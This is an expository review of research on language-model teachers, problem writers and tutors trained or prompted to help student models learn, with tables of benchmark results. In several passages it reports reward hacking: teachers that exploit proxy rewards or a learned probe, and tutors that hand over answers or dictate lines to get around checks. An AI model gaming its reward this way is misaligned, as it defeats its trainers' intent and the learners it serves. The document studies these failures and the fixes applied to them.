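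Sampling more answers helped much less. When students trained directly on the hard MATH problems with groups of 128 answers instead of 32, pass@32 rose by 2.8 points. The standard deviation between runs was 7.4 points, so a few of these students may have started to learn without a teacher.

Problems written by people were harder to beat. On MATH, the saved problems gave 75% of the gain from all 6,750 official training problems, but 128 of the official problems, chosen at random, gave nearly all of it. Anyone who already had about a hundred such problems would have done better to use them than to train a teacher. On HARP, the saved problems did about as well as 128 MATH problems and better than 128 HARP problems. SOAR is therefore most useful in fields that, unlike competition mathematics, have no easier problems to collect.

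### Measured progress against estimated difficulty

Most earlier systems in which a language model writes its own practice problems use a proxy reward. Sundaram and colleagues trained comparison teachers with a common one, called learnability. The student attempts each problem 32 times, and $s$ is the share of attempts that match the teacher's answer. The problem's score is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

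and the reward for a set is the average score of its problems. This takes much less computation. A round requires 8,192 student answers and no student training, whereas SOAR's students write about 41,000 answers in training alone.

This reward favours problems the student can barely solve, although Sundaram and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem solved in half of the attempts scores 0.5, and one solved once in 32 attempts scores 0.97. A problem also scores 0.97 if the teacher's answer is wrong and the student gives the same wrong answer once in 32 attempts. The formula does not depend on the hard problems the student is supposed to learn.

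On MATH, students reached a pass@32 of 14.1% with problems from the proxy-trained teachers and 19.1% with problems from the SOAR teachers. Results also varied about twice as much with the proxy-trained teachers. Some of these teachers wrote very useful problems, but one of the three led to little or no progress on any of the three benchmarks. Students of different SOAR teachers had similar learning curves. Three teachers are too few to estimate how often a proxy reward fails, but measured progress appears to be the more reliable reward.

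#### Loss of variety

The proxy-trained teachers' problems also became much more alike. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. For a set of 128 problems, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 128 if they are completely unrelated.

| Source of 128 problems | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 34.9 |
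| SOAR teacher trained on HARP | 34.7 |
| SOAR teacher trained on MATH | 32.0 |
| Saved problems | 28.3 |
| Proxy-trained teacher | 10.8 |

The proxy-trained teacher had lost about 70% of the original variety, probably because the proxy scores each problem separately. Once a teacher finds one kind of problem with the right difficulty, it can write 64 versions and earn the full reward. SOAR rewards the effect of a whole set, and a student that practises one kind of problem 64 times will probably improve less on varied hard problems.

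The proxy reward rose smoothly as variety fell, while SOAR's reward went up and down with each promotion. A researcher who watched only the reward curves would probably have preferred the teacher trained on the proxy reward, even though it was the worse teacher.

In *OpenSIR* (2025), a problem-writing model also became repetitive without an extra reward for diversity. *R-Diverse* (2026) warns that variety can be superficial, for instance when questions that look different exercise the same reasoning skills. The Vendi scores above might miss this, because they compare numerical summaries of the problems' text.

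Showing the teacher real problems creates a different risk, that it will copy them. In one experiment in *CompassPlay* (2026), a model received a theorem that the student had already proved and wrote a new one. Its reward was high if the two proofs would change the student's parameters in similar directions. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of the originals, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. With a plain difficulty reward, the share of near-copies was below 1%, so the copying came from rewarding similar parameter changes while showing the model an example.

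Real problems can still be useful to a teacher. In *GASP* (2026), the teacher starts from a programming problem that the student can't solve, writes an easier variant, and then writes a harder variant of the easy one. The student's success rate within 20 attempts on LiveCodeBench was 2.5% higher than with a teacher that had no real problems to start from. The student also solved some of the original hard problems, which no other method in the comparison achieved.

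### Why wrong answers did little harm

Sundaram and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to check the problems. A problem is "well-posed" if it is complete and solvable.

| Source of the problems | Well-posed | Correct answer | Ambiguous or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | 42.4% |
| Proxy-trained teacher | 63.5% | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| SOAR teacher | 70.0% | 36.5% | 21.3% |
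| Saved problems | 64.6% | 32.8% | 31.3% |

One of the teacher's problems is to find the area of a path one metre wide around a garden of 15 by 8 metres, and the answer it gives, 50 square metres, is correct. Another is to find $x$ from a single equation with two unknowns, and the answer given is 3.

Only about a third of the saved problems had correct answers, compared with over half of the proxy-trained teachers' problems, yet the saved problems helped students more. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure and coherence matter more than the correctness of its answer.

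RLOO itself suggests a simpler explanation for why the wrong answers did so little harm. When the teacher's answer is wrong, the student will rarely give the same one, so all 32 attempts usually get about the same low reward and the student's parameters barely change. The problem is wasted, but it doesn't teach the student anything false. (The student also earns a small reward for putting its answer in the right format. Students trained only on hard problems earn it too, so it can't explain the difference between them.)

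The problems with correct answers may well be enough. The saved sets contained 128 to 256 problems, so roughly 42 to 84 of them had correct answers. In another experiment on MATH, 64 new problems from a SOAR teacher helped students about as much on average as 128 did, although the results varied more. If 36.5% of those 64 had correct answers, that would have been only about 23 problems.

Wrong answers could do more damage when the student tends to make the same mistakes as the teacher, because training would then reinforce them. Shared mistakes are quite possible here because the teacher and student are copies of the same model. A quarter of the saved problems contained arithmetic errors.

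The experiments don't show how much correctness matters, because the proxy-trained teachers' problems were also much less varied. Training new students on the saved questions with corrected answers would test this directly, but Sundaram and colleagues did not report such a test.

SOAR improved the exercises the model wrote, but the trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself. Conversely, training Ma and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model to solve problems made it a better solver but not a better teacher.

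### Transfer of the problems and of the teacher

OlympiadBench was not used to train the teachers. To test whether the saved problems helped there, the researchers trained new students on them together with the hard OlympiadBench training problems. Pass@32 rose from 6.9% to 10.6% with the problems saved from MATH runs and to 12.0% with those from HARP runs. (The paper's text gives gains of 6 and 3 points, which don't match its table.) On the 158-problem test set, the table's gains equal about six and eight more solved problems, and the standard deviations are close to 3 points.

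The saved problems therefore helped with a goal they had not been selected for. But this is only weak evidence that the outer loop found especially general lessons, since 128 random MATH problems raised pass@32 to 14.6%. Almost any set of reasonable, easier problems may help a student that is stuck.

The result for the teaching policy was weaker. When the trained teachers wrote new problems, students reached 9.0% with the MATH teachers and 11.1% with the HARP teachers, compared with 9.1% with the proxy-trained teachers. The MATH and HARP teachers also had little advantage over the untrained teacher, although the HARP teachers' students had the highest peak.

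Even on MATH and HARP, where the trained teachers had an advantage, some students did just as well with the untrained model's problems. Sundaram and colleagues infer that the original model could already write useful problems and that the outer loop made it do so more reliably, mainly for the benchmarks that supplied the reward.

SOAR's design also gives the teacher little chance to transfer its skill. A frozen teacher receives the same instruction whatever the student and the goal, so it writes the same mixture of problems for a beginner in geometry as for an advanced student of algebra. The mixture can change during the outer loop, when promotions raise the student's level, but adapting it to a new goal takes more outer-loop training. In this respect, the policy is much like a teaching output, an exercise book with unlimited pages. A teacher that received a description of the goal and the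 student's recent mistakes could in principle learn to vary its problems, but that would be a different system, and it might start to copy the examples.

The evidence for student transfer is even narrower, because every student started from the same Llama parameters. The results show that the saved problems help in new training runs, but not that they help a larger model or one from another family. This would be easy to test, because the problems are plain text that any language model can train on.

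### Compute and larger models

Each SOAR run used 32 graphics processors for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 processor-hours. Training one new student for evaluation took about 96 processor-hours. Training a teacher therefore took as much compute as training 16 to 20 students, while students in the extra-sampling comparison had at most about four times the usual compute.

An equal budget would allow direct training with groups of at least 512 answers. For a problem with a 1 in 400 chance of success, a group of 512 would include at least one correct answer 72% of the time, compared with 27% for a group of 128. Direct training might then start to work. Training for longer with the usual groups probably wouldn't help, because the test scores of students trained that way eventually fell.

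*CompassPlay*, the only one of these studies to attempt an independent reproduction of SOAR, confirms that each reward takes a lot of compute. No public code was available, so *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model. Each round required 16 student training runs, yet the rewards for its 256 problems took only two to four different values. Twenty rounds used 109 processor-hours and led to lower accuracy than 200 rounds of *CompassPlay*'s own method, which used 95 processor-hours and estimates a problem's value without training a student. This is weak evidence of how well SOAR would work with a full budget, because it comes from a single, short run, and in the HARP run described above the first promotion came after round 20. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also ruled out fully retraining the student for every teacher update because it would take too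 much compute.

Sundaram and colleagues kept the main findings in the abstract of the ICML version but narrowed their claim about rewards. In the January abstract, they wrote that measured progress outperformed the "intrinsic reward schemes" of earlier work, but in the ICML abstract they refer only to learnability rewards. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because learnability was the only proxy they tested. In the 2026 slides *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram mentions new results with larger models, of 8 billion parameters, that follow the same trends, but gives no figures.

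## Does a language-model teacher need to be trained?

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about teaching before anyone trains it to teach. In SOAR, some students did as well with the untrained teacher's problems as with the trained teachers', even though the untrained teacher had no record of its students' mistakes. A capable model with such a record might teach as well as a trained one, without hundreds of student training runs. In this approach, which researchers call in-context adaptation, the teacher's parameters stay fixed and only its prompt changes.

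### Puzzles that follow the pass rate

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model teacher write programming puzzles in this way. The teacher starts from a snippet of existing code and writes a function, which the student has to reconstruct from a description and some inputs and outputs. After the student makes 32 attempts, the teacher receives the pass rate and a few right and wrong solutions, then rewrites the puzzle. For example, it tries to make the puzzle harder if the pass rate is above 65% and easier if it is zero.

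In one trial, the teacher wrote a puzzle about counting the ways that dice can add up to a given total, and the student solved it in seven of eight attempts. The teacher then limited the number of dice, and the student solved the new version in two of eight. Six rounds of rewriting per snippet produced about four times as many usable puzzles as six independent tries.

Adding 20,000 synthetic puzzles to 25,000 real problems, with the same amount of student training, improved programming results for three students of 8 to 32 billion parameters. It is less clear whether following the record made the lessons better. The record came from a stand-in for these students, and one model, GPT-OSS 120B, played both the teacher and the stand-in, which reasoned less. In another experiment, Sancaktar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on easy, medium and hard versions of the same puzzles.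 This student solved more of the medium and hard versions than one trained on unrelated puzzles of equal difficulty, but the two students' benchmark scores were nearly the same.

Sancaktar and colleagues also write that training the teacher brings no substantial improvement over training only the student. They had no trained teacher to test this with, and the claim comes from *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues in which a model learns by writing coding puzzles and solving them. The model is rewarded for writing puzzles that are neither trivial nor impossible. Teachers trained on this kind of difficulty reward were unreliable in SOAR's experiments. The small benefit from training on difficulty is therefore weak evidence against training a teacher on the student's measured progress.

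### Deciding how much of a solution to show

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen model, GPT-5.5, to supervise a student's reinforcement learning. Every 10 training steps, the teacher can run up to 15 queries about success rates, individual attempts and its own last three decisions. It then changes the help in the student's prompts. The help is general advice for a type of task and, in mathematics, the start of a worked solution. The student gets no help in the final test.

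The right amount of help depends on the student, since GRPO needs groups with both successes and failures. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

This is about 99% for $p=0.5$ but about 8% for $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$. The teacher should therefore show enough of a solution to make success possible but not certain.

One decision came at step 100 of a mathematics run with a 1.5-billion-parameter student. In the previous 10 steps, the student had attempted 2,560 problems eight times each. It failed every attempt on 575 of them and solved 156 every time, so 28.6% of the problems taught it nothing. The teacher requested statistics four times and then read some failed attempts. It noted that 119 of the 575 failed problems came with a quarter of the solution or less. When it had earlier raised such problems from 25% to 45% or 50%,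 more than half had stopped failing every time. It made these changes:

| Student's eight attempts | Share of the solution shown before | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 0–25% | +20 |
| All failed | 26–49% | +10 |
| Mixed, with more than half correct | 1% or more | −5 |
| All correct | 1% or more | −10 |

A problem with eight failures and 25% of its solution shown therefore went to 45%. Problems already at the maximum of 50% stayed there. The teacher also wrote two new pieces of general advice, one about using two-way tables, but the program rejected both because eight pieces were already in use.

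At the next update, the teacher reported that 86 of 117 failed problems had recovered after an increase from 25% to 50%. Some would have recovered without the increase. A student with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row about 17% of the time, and then has an 83% chance of at least one success in the next eight attempts with the same help.

QuestA uses a fixed schedule that shows the student half of each solution for 100 steps and a quarter after that. AutoScaffold's student averaged 62.4% on five competition benchmarks after 350 steps, compared with 61.1% for QuestA after 1,100. But Zhang and colleagues took QuestA's score from its own paper, and their student also received general advice, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference. With another student, AutoScaffold averaged 70.1%, compared with 70.0% for SAGE, which adjusts its hints by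 hand-written rules. Adjusting to the student's progress may well help, but a few rules seem to do this about as well as GPT-5.5.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the value of revising advice in an experiment with the household tasks in ALFWorld. At several points in training, they made three copies of the student and trained each for 20 more steps, one with the revised advice, one with the old advice and one with none. The copy with the revised advice did best every time.

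However, the teacher's own judgement was not enough. Before using new advice, the program normally tests the student on held-out tasks with the new advice, the old advice and no advice. When the researchers removed this check, final success in ALFWorld fell from 93.9% to 79.8%. The published figure for the same learning method with no teacher is 86.7%, so unchecked advice from a very capable model was worse than none. The check is fairly crude. In one update, the teacher dropped a piece of advice because the student completed 3 of 30 tasks with it and 4 of 30 without it.

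### Training the instructions instead of the model

An outer loop can also improve a teacher's instructions without changing its parameters. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoMaster* for a teacher that demonstrates tasks. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns to imitate the teacher's successful attempts, but a successful attempt can still contain bad habits. For instance, the teacher repaired a program that sometimes froze, then tested it only with the default four parallel workers. With better instructions, it also tested one, two and eight. Chen and colleagues call fine-tuning on attempts guided by these instructions Skill-FT.

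AutoMaster develops the instructions using an agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra. The agent reads attempts by the teacher and the student, drafts instructions, tries them on the teacher, and selects 512 attempts for the student to imitate. It then uses the trained student's results to revise its approach and starts again with the original student. The teacher is always DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview. The table compares AutoMaster with fine-tuning on 512 random successful attempts that the same teacher made without the instructions.

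| Benchmark | Student | Ordinary fine-tuning | AutoMaster | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 4 billion | 22.47% | 28.09% | 5.62 (1.12 to 10.49) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9 billion | 26.59% | 35.58% | 8.99 (2.25 to 16.10) |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 4 billion | 43.24% | 46.13% | 2.88 (−1.08 to 6.85) |
| BrowseComp | 9 billion | 46.85% | 51.53% | 4.68 (0.72 to 8.83) |
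| Doc2Repo (writing software) | 4 billion | 32.30% | 33.72% | 1.42 (−1.94 to 5.33) |
| Doc2Repo | 9 billion | 36.05% | 40.79% | 4.74 (0.65 to 8.93) |

The gains range from 1.42 to 8.99 points. Two of the six intervals include zero, and none accounts for variation between training runs. More seriously, the agent had up to five rounds and chose its final student using scores on these same benchmarks, while ordinary fine-tuning had one try. The best rounds scored 2.16 to 4.87 points higher than the first, and some of that difference may be due to chance.

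A fairer control lets the agent experiment in the same way but select only from the teacher's unguided attempts. AutoMaster beat this control in all six cases, by 0.36 to 10.49 points. So the instructions probably did improve the teaching, though by widely varying amounts. Students also scored 2.15 to 4.01 points higher when the instructions stayed in their training text, even though the test didn't include them.

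*Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (Yeo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) optimises the prompt given to a model that writes problems. The model, GPT-5-mini, starts with a prompt such as "Modify this problem" and writes variations on school mathematics problems, which a small student model attempts. A language model then criticises the problems, mainly for being too easy, and the optimisation software rewrites the prompt in response. After a few rounds, the prompt may include instructions to use fractions or add steps. GPT-5-mini edits the wording of the problem in one version of the method, and in the other it edits a short program that represents the mathematics, so that software can compute the correct answer.

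The next table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for students trained by GRPO. The writer is the same throughout.

| Student | What the writer changes | Plain prompt | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Program | 52.58% | 54.71% |
| 1.5 billion | Words | 53.27% | 52.60% |
| 3 billion | Program | 62.02% | 64.39% |
| 3 billion | Words | 63.36% | 62.57% |

Optimisation improved results by about 2 points when the writer worked on programs and slightly worsened them when it worked on words. Yeo and colleagues used four optimised prompts and found that results improved with more prompts, so variety may account for some of the gain. The feedback is also a proxy, because the student can't necessarily learn from a problem it gets wrong.

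### Replacing student attempts with a probe

PROPEL does train the problem writer's parameters, but it avoids most of the student attempts that such training usually requires. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, call a problem useful if the student solves it in one, two or three of eight attempts. They train the writer in three steps:

1. The original writer produces a pool of problems, and the student attempts each one eight times.
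2. A frozen copy of the writer reads each problem. A small network called a probe learns to predict from the copy's activations, the numbers inside it as it reads, whether the problem is useful.
3. The writer trains by reinforcement learning. An invalid problem earns −0.2, and a valid one earns the probe's score.

The third step does not involve the student. The probe reads a frozen copy, so the writer can raise its reward only by changing the text of its problems, not by changing its own activations.

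The probes scored only 59% to 66% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, but this was enough to shift the writer's output. For coding puzzles and a 3-billion-parameter student, the share of useful puzzles rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. A writer trained on real student attempts reached only 14.0%. One likely reason is that each puzzle counts as either useful or not. The writer learned from groups of four puzzles, and when 10% of puzzles are useful, about two thirds of groups contain no useful puzzle to reinforce. The probe still ranks the puzzles within those groups.

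#### How much the probe saves

Wolf and colleagues report 22,592 student attempts for PROPEL and 53,664 for training on real attempts. The lower figure appears incomplete. It equals eight attempts at each of the 2,824 puzzles used for training, which were 80% of a balanced set of 3,530. The researchers balanced the set by discarding surplus puzzles that were not useful, but the student had to attempt those too. About 15% of the original writer's valid puzzles were useful. At that rate, finding the 1,765 useful ones in the set would take roughly 93,000 attempts, so the probe would save attempts only from the second training run onwards.

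Reusing the probe is realistic, though. The same probe, still applied to the same frozen copy, helped train a writer from another model family, Mistral. The writer's share of useful puzzles rose from 5.2% to 9.6%.

#### How the writer exploits the probe

A teacher can exploit the probe, as with other proxy rewards. After training, about 74% of the coding puzzles were about sorting, up from 32%. One sorts a list, computes running totals and returns the last total, which is the sum of the list. The student solved it twice in eight attempts, so it counts as useful, but it may be hard because its description is confusing.

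Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the share of sorting puzzles only to 69%. It worked better to train a second probe on puzzles that the first had wrongly rated as useful, and again take the lower score. In a single run, this brought the most common topic back to 32% of puzzles while keeping the useful share at 15.3%. When the second probe was used alone, the writer produced very easy puzzles, and only 1.8% were useful.

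The probe is most valuable where attempts are slow. In another experiment, the writer planted bugs in real software for the student to repair, and a single attempt could take tens of minutes. The writer mostly learned to make harder bugs. On software absent from training, the share of bugs that were too easy fell from 72% to 20%, while the share that the student never repaired rose from 18% to 61%. The useful share rose from 10% (6 of 61) to 20% (29 of 148).

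Wolf and colleagues showed that training changed the problems the writer produced. They did not train any student on those problems, so their results do not show that students learn more from them.

### What the comparisons establish

| Method | Teacher stronger than the student? | Equal compute? | Trained and untrained versions of one teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles that follow the pass rate | Yes | For student training, but not for writing the puzzles | No |
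| AutoScaffold | Yes | No; fewer student steps than QuestA, plus the teacher and its checks | No |
| AutoMaster | Yes | For fine-tuning, but not for the agent's experiments | No, only its instructions changed |
| Optimised prompts | Yes | No, the optimisation was extra | No, only its prompt changed |
| PROPEL | Similar size for puzzles, same model for bugs | No, the comparison counted only student attempts | Yes, but judged by difficulty alone |

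None of these comparisons matched total compute. The first four show that a strong model can teach without any change to its parameters, especially if someone tests its advice on the student. None of those four included a trained teacher, so they don't show whether training would help.

GPT-5.5 contains far more knowledge about household tasks and mathematics than a student with 1.5 billion parameters, and some of the gain may come from that knowledge rather than from skill at teaching. The difference in strength also limits who can use the method, because a company that wants to improve the strongest model available has no stronger teacher to prompt.

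SOAR and JOLT are better evidence that training can help, since both compared trained and untrained versions of the same teacher by what students learned. However, neither showed a clear benefit on new tasks. The most informative experiment would give SOAR's untrained teacher the student's record and let it use the outer loop's compute to revise and test its problems. Until someone runs that experiment, it makes sense to try prompting a stronger model first, where one exists. GPT-5.5 cost Zhang and colleagues between $2.35 and $5.57 per training run, not counting the checks on the student.

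## Tutors rewarded for what the student can do alone

A language model can learn from the text in its context as well as through changes to its parameters. A tutor can therefore talk a student through a problem, test the student and earn a reward based on the result without changing the student's parameters. This takes much less computation than SOAR, where every reward required several student training runs. A typical training run in *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) simulated about 25,600 conversations and took 10 to 12 hours on eight GPUs, plus separate machines for the student and the judges.

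The tutor's words are still in the student's context during a test given straight after the conversation, so a student that does well may only be copying them.

### Why a tutor learns to give away the answer

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor. They rewarded it for the share of correct answers the student gave when trying the same problem again after the conversation, with the whole conversation still in view.

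One of Macina and colleagues' problems shows what goes wrong. If $m$ is a root of $x^2-2x-7=0$, what is $m^2-2m+1$? The student solves this 37.5% of the time without help. A good tutor might ask what the equation implies about $m^2-2m$, so that the student notices that it equals 7 and adds 1. Suppose this raises the student's success rate to 70%. A tutor that says "the answer is 8" would raise it to nearly 100% and get a higher reward. But if the next problem asks for $r^2-5r+10$, where $r$ is a root of $x^2-5x-4=0$, the student needs the method to get 14, and being told the previous answer doesn't help.

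Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

$$R=p-\lambda\,\mathbf 1[\text{a judge objects}]$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct answers, and the judges are language models that check whether the tutor gave away the answer or was unhelpful. In the example, teaching gets a higher reward than telling only if $\lambda$ is above 0.3. If the tutor's questions had raised success to just 45%, $\lambda$ would have to be above 0.55, so the right penalty depends on the problem, the student and the tutor's current skill.

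Without a penalty, the student's success on test problems rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. For the untrained tutor, the figures were 11.3 points and 29.3%. With a penalty of 1.5, the tutor gave away the solution in only 5.4% of conversations, and the student improved by 21.2 points. But tutors gave away more solutions with a penalty of 1 than with 0.75. With low penalties, some tutors left the student only a last step such as "2+3=?".

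### Students with hidden preferences

The tutor in *Sherpa* has 8 billion parameters, and its student, a weaker model from the same Qwen3 family, has 1.7 billion. Each student has a preference that the tutor must infer, such as wanting its latest mistake explained or wanting to compare two approaches. An episode has five steps:

1. The tutor solves the problem privately and keeps its solution as notes.
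2. At each of up to ten turns, it reads the conversation so far, reasons privately and writes a message to the student.
3. A language model checks whether the message contains the final answer and whether it fits the student's preference.
4. If the message fails either check, the tutor gets a scripted complaint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan, and the student never receives the message. Otherwise the student replies.
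5. The student attempts the problem eight times with the accepted messages and its replies in view, and eight times without them. The difference in accuracy is the tutor's reward, $R$.

The researchers added the checks because student models that were only told their preference usually kept working on the problem even when the tutor taught in the wrong way.

Progress is measured only once, at the end, but the reward varies from turn to turn. An accepted message gets $R$ and a blocked one gets 0. The program then compares each message with those at the same turn in other conversations about the same problem, much as RLOO compares answers. Varying the reward by turn mainly saved computation. After 500 updates, a tutor given the same reward for every turn had done almost as well, but training it used about 60% more tokens.

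The test without the conversation is only a baseline. With fixed parameters and an empty context, the student is the same model it was before the lesson, so no tutor can change its score. The tutor can raise only the other score, which measures the student on the same problem when it can see the tutor's messages. The answer check blocks the simplest shortcut, but in the example above, the message "$m^2-2m$ equals 7, so add 1 to that" should pass because it does not contain the number 8.

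The next table shows the student's accuracy after tutoring. Without help, the Qwen student scored 36%. The first two columns separate the four types of student used to train the full system from three new types. The last two columns are for students from other model families, averaged over all seven types. The earlier method is the one from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, applied to the same 8-billion-parameter model.

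| Tutor | Four training types | Three new types | Gemma student, 1 billion | Llama student, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.1% | 47.9% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| Earlier method | 55.4% | 49.1% | 14.0% | 38.5% |
| Trained only with students without a preference | 54.8% | 48.3% | 13.1% | 33.1% |
| Trained with all four types | 72.0% | 65.1% | 21.7% | 53.5% |

The tutor's skill clearly transferred to new student models, unlike that of the other two trained tutors. Across all seven types, accuracy with the Qwen student rose from 48.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.1% reached when the tutor was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a strong general-purpose model. It is less clear that variety was the main reason. A tutor trained only with students who wanted the problem broken into subgoals reached 68.2% overall, although it did worse on the new types (59.9%). Much of the gain may come from learning to explain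 the plan of a solution.

A larger share of the trained tutor's messages passed the checks, 57.4% compared with 44.6% for the untrained tutor. A single accepted message from the trained tutor improved the student's accuracy by 24.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the untrained tutor. But the trained tutor delivered fewer accepted messages per conversation, 1.4 compared with 2.6. This could be efficient teaching, or the tutor could be writing out most of the solution at once. Testing the student on a second problem would distinguish the two.

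### Testing the student with its own notes

Macina and colleagues designed such a test. Their title refers to a dilemma from education research: with too little help a student gets stuck, and with too much the tutor does the work. They set three conditions for a reward that favours teaching:

- Transfer: the student is tested on a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story.
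- Student's notes only: the program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", so the student sees only what it wrote during the conversation.
- A cost for telling: the tutor earns −0.2 if a judge model finds that it handed over the solution or made a factual error.

Only the student's notes can carry over from the lesson. If the student wrote "$m^2-2m=7$, so the answer is $7+1$", it can imitate that line in the problem about $r$, but if the tutor wrote it, the line is no longer available. A tutor can get around this by dictating the line and asking the student to repeat it. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do this during development, and their judge rejects such conversations.

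For a conversation that passes the judge's checks, the reward is based on the normalised gain

$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}}$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the student's success rates on the variant before and after tutoring. A rise from 37.5% to 50% gives a gain of 0.2, a fifth of the possible improvement. If the student gets worse, the reward is the plain difference. Long messages and long private reasoning reduce a positive reward.

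Macina and colleagues call the full recipe EDUARDO. They tested each condition by training 4-billion-parameter tutors without it. The last two columns of the table come from MathDial and Eedi, two collections of tutoring conversations with human teachers. Each tutor wrote the next reply in the middle of a conversation, and a separate scoring model compared it with the human teacher's reply.

| 4-billion-parameter tutor | Gain on the variant | Hands over the solution | Beats the human reply, MathDial | Beats the human reply, Eedi |
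|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.10 | 17% | 30% | 39% |
| EDUARDO | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| Without transfer | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's messages | 0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |
| Without the judge's checks | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |

The gain is almost the same in all four trained versions, so the reward hardly distinguishes teaching from telling. Hiding the tutor's messages removes the incentive to give away answers but does not penalise doing so, and as Macina and colleagues write, "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Without the judge, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often. On MathDial, removing transfer hurt performance the most. The low figure of 13% is unreliable because that tutor often ran out of space while reasoning. It sent the student an empty message in 27% of its turns, compared with 70% for the untrained tutor.

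The gain also includes progress that has little to do with the tutor. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model that gave away the solution in 93% of conversations still achieved a gain of 0.14, apparently because the student later benefited from its own attempts in the conversation. During development, some tutors earned rewards for messages without content. A conversation with a tutor that offers no help would therefore be a fairer baseline than the student's score before any conversation.

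### From 4 to 27 billion parameters

Macina and colleagues used the same settings for four sizes of tutor. Each cell shows the result before and after training.

| Tutor size | Gain on the variant | Hands over the solution | Beats the human reply, MathDial | Beats the human reply, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.10 → 0.25 | 17% → 31% | 30% → 78% | 39% → 72% |
| 9 billion | 0.22 → 0.25 | 23% → 25% | 38% → 82% | 57% → 78% |
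| 14 billion | 0.19 → 0.21 | 98% → 32% | 70% → 71% | 66% → 67% |
| 27 billion | 0.22 → 0.29 | 9% → 9% | 82% → 89% | 84% → 82% |

The two smallest tutors improved most, but some of that may come from learning to finish a reply, since the untrained 9-billion-parameter model also sent many empty messages. The 14-billion-parameter tutor mainly stopped handing over solutions. The largest tutor had the highest gain of any tested, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.21), though unlike Gemini, it had trained with this student.

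TutorMoments, a benchmark based on real tutoring transcripts, tests tutors with a different simulated student, Gemini 3.7 Flash. A judge scores each tutor from 0 to 1 on three qualities.

| 27-billion-parameter tutor | Fits help to the student's needs | Demands rigour | Avoids too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| EDUARDO, plain prompt | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
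| Untrained, prompt with the scoring rules | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO, prompt with the scoring rules | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The trained behaviour carried over to conversations with another student. But a better prompt, which included the scoring rules, improved the untrained model about as much as training did, and by more on two of the three qualities. That prompt gave the model an advantage, since a tutor would not normally know the scoring rules. Training still added a little to what the prompt achieved, and the trained tutor used roughly 150 tokens of private reasoning per turn, compared with about 1,000 for the untrained one.

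Training also changed how the tutor taught. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves. Macina and colleagues regard this as a discovery because such requests aren't part of the reward, though the training prompt partly suggested the idea by stating that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words. The tutor also stopped assigning independent work. Each conversation covers only one problem, so the tutor isn't rewarded for preparing the student to manage without it later.

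### Other models and people

The evidence that these tutors can teach other language models is fairly encouraging. *Sherpa*'s tutor raised the test scores of students from two new model families, and EDUARDO's behaviour carried over to a new student, although TutorMoments measures the quality of tutoring, not what the student learned. All of these tests were in mathematics. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that training with one frozen student risks fitting the tutor to that student's failures, and that they measured only near transfer within mathematics. They also compared conditions using only one run of each version, at one size, so the results can suggest what a condition does but can't establish that it is necessary.

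Neither team measured whether people learn more. In *Sherpa*, 96 experienced high-school teachers compared replies by the trained and untrained tutors and preferred the trained tutor's in 79.6% of judgements, not counting ties, but no student took a test afterwards. The comparison also did not test whether the tutor could infer a student's preference, because the student's last message in each conversation stated it openly.

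*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that 10 measured human learning and only one measured transfer or delayed retention. Some controlled studies did find that people learned more with a language-model tutor. In one, a five-month trial in high schools, a system used reinforcement learning to choose practice problems, and its students did better on an unassisted final exam than students given a fixed sequence. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve teaching for people, but the system learned which problems to assign, not how to hold a conversation. Another tutor increased engagement but had no significant short-term advantage over reading.

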